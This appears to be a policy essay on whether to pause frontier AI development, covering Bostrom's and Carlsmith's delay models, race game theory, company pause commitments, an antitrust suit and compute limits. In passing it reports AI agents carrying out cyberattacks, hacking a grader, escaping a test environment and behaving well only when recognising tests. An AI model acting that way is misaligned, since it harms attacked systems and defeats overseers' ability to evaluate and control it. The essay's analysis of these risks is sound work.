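Opponents also argue that restraint leads to a dangerous jump in capability when it ends. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, but the number of chips doubles each year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. When the pause ends, developers have four times as many chips, each nine times as effective, so their next models could use the equivalent of 36 times the compute of the last ones. Bostrom fears that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have missed the chance to get used to the models in between.

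But without the pause, developers would have made the same 36-fold advance over those two years, with two years less safety research to draw on. So the overhang makes matters worse only if the suddenness of the jump does more harm than the extra research does good. Governments can also release the overhang gradually, for example by allowing a sixfold increase and then requiring tests before allowing another. They can make it smaller by limiting chips and research as well as training, though this brings back the worries about surveillance.

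An agreement to pause AI development is dangerous if it collapses without warning, because nobody would then control the jump in capabilities that follows. A pause that may collapse needs to produce enough safety research to justify the risk of that jump.

Timing can make a pause backfire in other ways. Bostrom points out that if people pause too early and learn nothing, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. Warnings that seem to come to nothing could discredit the people who gave them. A pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, if people postpone resuming each time the date arrives. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single project or world body controlled the timing.

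### Bostrom's surgical patient

Delay has a downside even if the restraint works perfectly. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will die of the disease without it. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first. By his count about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

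He considers only what is best for people now alive and leaves future generations for another paper. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that if a superintelligence works as intended, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That exceeds 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

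The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it is not an argument against waiting a few years for a safer launch. Bostrom's main model addresses whether to wait.

In the model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and safety research reduces the risk that the launch fails by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting a year lowers it by about 5 percentage points. Half of the people who die during that year would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the net loss from waiting is only about 1.2 points, and waiting is clearly worth it. At a risk of 10%, another year lowers the risk by just 1 point and the net loss is about 2.2 points, so people should already have launched.

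Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the launch risk falls. If the risk falls by a tenth a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch risk people should accept is about 19%. The starting risk affects how long people need to wait but not how much risk they should accept at the end, so it does not appear in the expression.

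| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 99% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | None | None | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

When safety research is fast, the starting risk makes little difference. If research cuts the risk by 50% a year, raising the starting risk of catastrophe from 50% to near-certainty adds only one year to the wait. When research is very slow, launching is optimal in the model even at risks that most people would find appalling, because delay barely reduces them. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

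Some of these results change sharply with the model's assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people care less about the distant future, so that each year counts 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. Changes like these matter less when safety research is fast.

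Bostrom then considers scenarios in which safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and at 5% a year for five years after that. A risk of 50% would then drop to about 26% in the first 16 months, but only to about 20% after five more years. In many of these scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a couple of years. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system quickly and then be prepared to slow down before fully deploying it.

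The model supports restraint at the last stage but not earlier. If the decision-maker can also choose how quickly to reach that stage, hurrying is often the best choice in the model. When getting there would normally take five years and the starting risk is 20%, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than the default, even with a 1.3-year pause. This result depends on people being able to stop once they reach the last stage, which is harder if AI is improving itself and several companies are racing.

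Häggström calls the position in Bostrom's paper accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström would have less time to wait than the average person in Bostrom's model, which implies that older and sicker people should generally want an earlier launch. Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, since it leaves out future people and the ways attempts to change the timing could go wrong.

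### When a year of delay pays

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is much too high. An annual rate of one in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 200 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. About 60 million do, or 0.75%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The two rates differ because the model spreads deaths evenly across ages, whereas most people die late in life. The actual rate is the better guide for a delay of a few years, but it becomes too low for very long delays because the people now alive will be older by then.

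Carlsmith also considers how delay affects humanity as a whole. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could destroy humanity before it builds a safe superintelligence. He puts the risk of such a catastrophe at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century without AI. Even if superintelligence eliminated these risks, a year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

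Suppose the AI risk is 20%, so launching now gives a person an 80% chance of reaching the good outcome. The person has a 99.25% chance of surviving a year's delay, so waiting gives them the same chance of the good outcome if the chance of a safe launch rises to 80% / 0.9925 = 80.6%. Research therefore has to cut the AI risk by 0.6 percentage points, or about 3% of its level. For humanity's survival, with a 0.1% background risk, the required cut is only 0.08 percentage points.

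The cut in risk needed to justify a delay is small when AI risk is large, but hard to achieve when the risk is small. If the risk is 1%, a year of delay would have to remove three quarters of it to benefit people now alive, and a tenth of it to improve humanity's chances. A sceptic who puts the risk that low can therefore reject a long delay without being callous. Carlsmith uses this reasoning to object to demanding a proof of safety.

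### Future people and a more dangerous world

The answer also depends on how much weight future people get. A year of delay loses about 0.75 points if only people now alive count, and 0.1 if only humanity's long-term survival counts. The loss is about 0.43 points if the two get equal weight, and 0.17 if the future gets nine tenths of the weight. Carlsmith gives future generations a great deal of weight and considers leaving them out a glaring moral omission. He concludes that an ideally coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for at least a few years.

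Bostrom's formula shows how much these choices matter over a longer period. The table assumes that the AI risk starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. For humanity's survival, it also assumes superintelligence eliminates the background risk.

| What counts | Background risk a year | AI risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
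| People now alive, at the actual death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Humanity's survival in a more dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 8 years |

The increase from eight months to 11 years comes entirely from correcting the death rate. It is somewhat exaggerated, because people now alive would die faster as they aged, but it shows that Bostrom's preference for short delays depends heavily on that one figure. The 29 years optimistically assume that research would keep removing a tenth of the risk every year for decades. If it removed only 2% a year, waiting for humanity's sake would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 5%. This fits *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which found, to Binder's surprise, that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who value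 their own survival should accept more risk than that, so better safety techniques might tempt them to build sooner.

In the table's last row, the world becomes ten times more dangerous during the delay. That might happen because existing AI, which a pause on new models would not remove, helps more people make biological weapons while defences lag behind. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the best defence against such dangers is stronger AI, a pause prolongs them. Bostrom finds that even a doubling of the death rate can cut the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

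Carlsmith points out that rising danger can also be a reason to pause early rather than hurry. If AI makes the world more dangerous as it advances, people who intend to pause at all may do better to pause before dangerous abilities spread. They can also use limited AI to improve medicine and biological defences during the delay, which reduces the harm of waiting. And since the first years after the launch of a safe superintelligence might still be dangerous, launching early may prevent less harm than the models assume.

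### What the time buys

All these calculations depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown because studying the models of the day to learn about dangerous AI seemed like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

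OpenAI agents carried out the cyberattacks that helped to change his mind. They sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. Researchers could only speculate about such behaviour in 2023, but they can now look for the training that caused it, change that training and see whether the behaviour returns.

In terms of Bostrom's model, Amodei is claiming that *r* has risen. He argues in his second essay that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. But his argument for waiting until now could also justify waiting longer, since next year's models will probably be even more instructive. At some point the models become too dangerous to learn from. Nobody knows where that point is, which is a reason to slow down before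 reaching it.

Anthropic's research gives some support to Amodei's optimism. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test but not performance on separate audits.

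That last result shows how easily a developer can mistake a better score for a safer model. But the study also suggests that researchers can find methods with broader effects, which is the kind of progress a delay is supposed to allow.

Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carried over and some didn't, since Lindsey was describing what often happens across much broader efforts. Together, the two accounts suggest that alignment researchers make discoveries in months, but that developers can't yet count on those discoveries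 to work in untested situations. Loss of control would probably happen in such a situation.

### How to tell whether the risk is falling

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a fraction of a percentage point, so no experiment will show directly that a year of delay has reduced the risk by more than Carlsmith's break-even amount. Researchers would have to look for large improvements in things they can measure and judge how much each one lowers the risk of catastrophe.

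A year's delay can be worthwhile even if little of the improvement seen in safety tests carries over to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that risk is 20%, and a year's work halves the rate of serious misbehaviour in tests. If only a tenth of that improvement carries over, the risk falls by a twentieth, to 19%. That one-point cut is more than the 0.6 points needed to justify the delay for people now alive. If none of the improvement carries over, because the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the year's work does not reduce the risk.

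A convincing test would therefore hold capability fixed and keep the questions secret. Outside evaluators could audit a model, give the developer three months to improve its alignment without making it more capable, then audit it again in settings the developer has never seen. If misbehaviour fell from 40 cases in 10,000 to 20, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluators could repeat the audit after the developer had trained the model further for ordinary work, to see whether the improvement lasts.

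Researchers could also plant hidden flaws in models and ask other teams to find them without telling them what to look for. If the teams found 30% of the flaws one quarter and 60% the next, their methods would be improving. It would also be a sign of progress if researchers began to predict in writing most of the next model's serious failures before it existed, since Conitzer doubts that anyone clearly foresaw several recent safety failures.

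Anthropic's 14-day waits could provide evidence about shorter delays if the company or its embedded evaluators recorded when they found each serious flaw in a new model. If they find nearly all the flaws in the first five days and few turn up in the months that follow, a longer wait would probably add little. If they are still finding new ones on day 14, the wait is too short. Bostrom similarly argues that, for tests in general, a fixed date is worse than a rule that responds to the results. In one of his scenarios, testing lets people launch two years sooner on average, and in another it leads them to wait almost two years longer.

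## Would competitors also hold back?

A developer may believe that a year's delay would make AI much safer and still refuse to wait because it expects its rivals to carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, describes this as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". If that is right, goodwill will achieve very little and only an enforced agreement can slow the race. But cooperation may be easier than that, depending on how much each side fears the technology and how much it fears losing to the other.

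### Three ways to describe the race

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, even though both would be better off cooperating. In a stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so none has a reason to leave unless he fears that somebody else will.

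A company that knows its rivals have stopped will race ahead to profit from their caution if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but will stop too if they are in a stag hunt.

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used both games to explain why countries that want peace still arm. He also described the security dilemma, in which many of the things a country does to make itself safer make other countries less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. A country that builds the most powerful AI purely to protect itself would alarm its neighbours in the same way, even if they were sure it could control what it had built.

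Jervis thought the security dilemma depends most on how badly a country would suffer if it cooperated and its rival did not. A country that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see what the rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could survive such cheating, while the programme's advocates expected catastrophe if the Russians got the bomb first.

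Repetition also helps competitors hold back. Jervis points out that players who expect to meet indefinitely can treat a prisoner's dilemma much like a stag hunt, since each can punish the other later. AI companies release new models often enough for this to work, but it would fail if a single round could decide the contest permanently.

### A worked example

Carlsmith argues that AI may be closer to a stag hunt. In his example, each of two countries expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The first two figures differ because each country trusts itself slightly more than the other.

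To find out which game they are playing, give each outcome a value. Extinction is worth 0, a world order led by the country itself is worth 1, and one led by its rival is worth *w*. If neither rushes, they share an order worth the midpoint, (1 + *w*)/2. If both rush, each comes first half the time. The country can then expect:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.9 × (1 + *w*)/2 = 0.45 + 0.45*w* | 0.4*w* |
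| **Country rushes** | 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4*w* = 0.25 + 0.2*w* |

If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because 0.25 + 0.2*w* is greater than 0.4*w* for any *w* below 1.25, and nobody values a rival's victory that highly. If the rival holds back, the country should also hold back as long as *w* is above about 0.11, because 0.45 + 0.45*w* is then greater than 0.5. Even a government that thought a rival's victory would destroy four fifths of the future's value (*w* = 0.2) would have no reason to break a slowdown it trusted the rival to keep. Below 0.11, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would still rather hold back together than race, but each would do better by rushing alone.

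A stag hunt can still end in a race if the players don't trust each other. In this example, if *w* is 0.5, a country should hold back when it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 84% if *w* is 0.2 and falls to 23% if *w* is 0.8. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make restraint easier by raising *w*, even if it didn't improve monitoring.

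Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces that its rival will surely race gives the rival a reason to do so. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian–Afghan border. The memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

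The incentives can also favor restraint more strongly than in a stag hunt. In the table, only the first superintelligence matters. But if both countries finish and either system can destroy everyone, humanity survives only when both are safe. With independent risks of 50% and 60%, that happens 20% of the time. When *w* is 0.5, a country whose rival is racing can expect a payoff of 0.15 if it joins and 0.2 if it stays out. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

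### When one side does not believe in the risk

This assumes that both governments accept the same estimates of the danger. With *w* still at 0.5, one government might think every risk is half as large: 25% if it builds first, 30% if the rival does and 5% if neither rushes. It would then expect 0.75 from rushing alone and only 0.71 from joint restraint, so it would rush even if it were certain that the other side was waiting. But it would still sign an enforceable agreement, because it expects only 0.55 if both rush.

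A government that sees no risk has no reason to sign an agreement to hold back. It expects a payoff of 0.75 whether both sides race or both hold back, and it would lose the technology's benefits during the delay. Even if the other government is convinced of the danger, it faces a rival that will race regardless, so it races too.

Chinese leaders who worry about loss of control still have to guess whether US leaders share that worry, so Sacks's public doubts about the danger may make restraint harder abroad as well as in the United States.

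### What formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competing teams would choose to be. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which is safe with probability *s*. A team values its own safe AI at 1, another team's safe AI at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The enmity *e* equals 1 − *w* in the example above.

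If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which is once in *n* races. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is larger than *en*. The danger increases with both the number of teams, *n*, and the enmity between them, *e*.

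Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

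Knowing rivals' capabilities makes things more dangerous in this race, because teams that know they are close together skimp on safety to get ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker teams take the risks.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) add luck to their model of a race, so the better performer does not always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. They found that a race is usually safer when countries know each other's capabilities than when they have to guess, because countries that find they are far apart in capability compete less. When decisiveness is high, however, the danger from countries that find they are closely matched outweighs this benefit.

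Guessing at a rival's progress can also be dangerous. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by the time Americans learned of the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

In both models, each side chooses its level of care once and cannot respond to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two profit-seeking companies adjust their speed at any moment. The companies risk a disaster whenever the more capable one is beyond a safety threshold, which advances steadily. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, constant racing is not stable, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival always races. At intermediate risk, both racing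 and going slowly can last, as in a stag hunt, and either company can keep the other slow by threatening to race if the other speeds up.

That threat works only if companies can see each other cheat. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see a rival's new model only when it is deployed. The longer the delay before deployment, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating before anyone reacts, so at intermediate risk pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten it by reporting on models before release. Secrecy might make a single race safer, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but it prevents companies from detecting cheating, which they must do to keep an agreement.

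Competitors need to trust each other as well as see what the others are doing. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two companies that cannot start again once they stop. Each suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, two rational companies race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can make matters worse at first, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

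### Why self-improvement makes a lead worth more

If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow. Suppose research becomes ten times faster once AI reaches a certain level, and one company reaches that level three months before its rival. In those three months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in thirty.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this makes the race more decisive. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and over 99% when it is 50. Cutting corners to gain that lead is therefore hardly worthwhile when decisiveness is 1 but very tempting when it is 50. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It includes a similar "winner's advantage", which ranges from nothing to winner-takes-all.

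Coming second is also worse in a more decisive race. If a rival with a lead could dominate everyone else permanently, a government might lower *w* from 0.5 to 0.05, which turns Carlsmith's example from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis's cautious country, which waits to see what others do, may act too late.

But self-improvement probably makes rushing more dangerous too, because people have less time to understand each new system. If the risk from building first rose from 50% to 60%, rushing alone would be worth only 0.4. Joint restraint would be worth at least 0.45 even if *w* were zero, so the game would be a stag hunt again. Governments may notice the larger prize before the larger risk, though, which would encourage them to race.

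Fudenberg and Koh's later model shows what extra speed does to the balance. Let *v* be the companies' top speed, *g* the speed of safety progress, α the rate at which a company's progress raises its own profits, and β the rate at which it lowers its rival's. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, only racing can last when that risk is below (*v* − *g*)(α − β), and only pacing when it is above (*v* − *g*)α. The paper sets *v* to 1, but the formulas can be rescaled to other speeds. With α = 2 and β = 1, they give:

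| Top speed | Speed of safety progress | Only racing lasts below a risk of | Only pacing lasts above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In this model, if AI doubles the speed of capability research alone, the risk has to be three times as high before companies hold back. Even if AI doubles the speed of safety research too, the risk has to be twice as high, because companies give up more growth by staying at the safety threshold. The units are arbitrary and the model leaves out a lot, but it suggests that automating safety research would not by itself make competitors more willing to wait.

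### What became of the promises to pause

Several companies once promised to stop at dangerous thresholds whatever their competitors did. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to these "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay it until certain safeguards are in place. For instance, a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would need safeguards that reliably kept users from getting that help, and security that kept terrorists from stealing its weights.

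OpenAI's framework at the time allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was below "critical", the level above "high". Anthropic committed to pausing deployment and development whenever its safeguards fell behind. Google DeepMind gave itself more room by saying it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols". The guide expressed hope that people who disagreed about how soon the danger would come could all accept such promises, since a company that never reached the threshold would have little to do beyond testing.

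In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the central part of its promise, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), the company no longer commits to delaying potentially dangerous work on its own if it believes it lacks a significant lead.

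By June, Anthropic was calling for a pause that depended on several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopping under the same conditions. In July, employees of the leading companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

Critics suspected that Anthropic's June appeal was marketing, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Self-interest may have played a part, but game theory also predicts the change. A promise to stop regardless of what others do is hard to keep when others are racing, whether the situation is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. So we know from the record that unconditional promises are fragile, but not whether companies would keep conditional ones.

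At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he answered, and Amodei agreed. Their answers fit a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to hold back as long as the others do. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to stop, and would say the same thing while planning to cheat. Only a company's behaviour after others had slowed down would show which situation it was in. Anthropic's 14-day wait offers an easy test, since rivals could match it without giving up much.

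Companies that are behind may be the hardest to persuade to hold back. The main finding of one laboratory study is in its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between countries, a moderately hostile country that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. That would make a close race more worrying than one with a clear leader, at least between moderately hostile countries.

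### The antitrust suit

In a stag hunt, each company would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, so the companies have to reassure one another. In the United States, this may be illegal. On 3 September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), from lawmakers in New York, Illinois and California, called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it. Fifteen days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

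According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the main rivals harm consumers if they agree to progress more slowly than competition would require. They say such an agreement makes paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. Their evidence is mostly public, and Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) notes that the complaint is built from the companies' own statements. On 12 September, Amodei published his call for pacing, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

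The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not require companies to develop products as fast as they can. The case therefore depends partly on whether four executives who publicly support the same idea have agreed to anything. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. OpenAI has slowed down on its own at least twice. Altman said it paused training after its agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and Fortune reported another pause in September after agents escaped a secure test environment again.

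Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies.

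The Trump administration was also skeptical. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust shield. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse.

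The companies may not need an antitrust waiver for much of what they want to do. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether an agreement among competitors to slow the release of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Sharing safety test results is easier to defend than agreeing to release weaker products or to release them later, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

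A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid most of this trouble, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. It would also give each company more reason to believe that the others would slow down.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

No American law or waiver would reassure China, which might keep racing because it fears what the United States would do with a decisive lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could make such a lead less frightening. "Restraint" here means not using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if the United States could. The paper is mainly about preventing a rival from attacking before America gets too far ahead, but it notes that the same fear could also push rivals into reckless AI development. In Carlsmith's example, a believable promise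 of this restraint would raise the rival's *w*.

A promise is believable only if breaking it would be unattractive or impossible. One way to do this is "tying hands", which means making a commitment that would be damaging to break. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty and risk America's reputation on it. But if breaking the promise would mean a loss of 10 and permanent dominance a gain of 100, an aggressive government would make the promise and break it later.

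Penalties that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem: a government may be sincere, but its successor may not be, and even the same leaders may change once dominance is within reach.

"Foreclosure guarantees" are meant to solve both problems by making it very hard or impossible to threaten a rival's survival, whoever is in charge. Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would prevent AIs from having certain capabilities, and more speculative devices such as escrow mechanisms and active shields. They also suggest measures that need no technical breakthrough, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that models follow, and changing who can authorise the use of AI and how. They expect a country to need several of these together, and think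 reassurance would be hardest if a rival were certain that America alone was about to gain such power.

Rivals are unlikely to be that certain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that America would get it first, and a 50% chance that America would use it to destroy their state. Together, these imply a 12.5% chance of the outcome they fear. If American measures halved the last estimate, the total would drop to about 6%, and an attack or a reckless race might then seem more dangerous.

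A promise to slow down is weak evidence that a developer would hold back, because even a reckless developer can speak in favour of pacing without giving anything up. Plan A proposes putting each country's new data centres within its rival's reach. That would be much stronger evidence, because a later government that wanted to race could not simply back out and keep the chips.

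## Do limits on computing power still work when AI does the research?

When each rival will hold back only if the others do, they all need a limit they can check, and most proposals limit compute. Chips come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, so people can count them, unlike ideas. But a better training method helps a developer as much as more chips would. A limit on compute therefore weakens as methods improve, and AI may soon improve them much faster than people have.

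### How better methods erode a limit

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. This is close to the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assumed for their treaty. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues put many benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and estimated a much faster gain, about sixfold a year.

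If the leading company stops training new models and a project with a tenth of its compute continues, the project catches up once methods become ten times as efficient. If the compute needed halves every eight months, this takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, it takes 15 months. A project with a hundredth of the leader's compute takes exactly twice as long, because it needs two tenfold gains.

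| Project's compute, compared with the leader's | Months to draw level if compute needs halve every 8 months | At sixfold a year | If AI then doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 27 | 15 | 8 |
| A hundredth | 53 | 31 | 15 |
| A thousandth | 80 | 46 | 23 |

The last column assumes that AI doubles the faster rate, so methods become 36 times as efficient in a year. Even without AI's help, the dates are uncertain. The 2024 estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so a project with a tenth of the compute might need 17 to 47 months.

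Taking chips away from a project delays it less than one might expect. Inspectors who find and remove 90% of a project's chips delay it by 27 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. To double the delay, they have to find and remove 90% of the remaining chips.

### How a pause would change the pace

Methods might improve more slowly during a pause than they did before, when the number of researchers and the compute they used were both growing quickly. Suppose the amount of research done each year had been doubling annually and then stays flat. The total research ever done, which used to double every 12 months, takes 17 months to double the next time, then 35, then 69. If new ideas depend on that total, progress slows even though research continues at the same pace. It would slow further if companies had less reason to fund research they could not use, or if governments banned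 some of it.

A small project may also gain less from new methods than a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the field's innovations on small models. These innovations and others from the literature together explained less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as training runs get bigger, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A project with a thousandth of the leader's compute would have small training runs, so the table's dates are probably too early for it.

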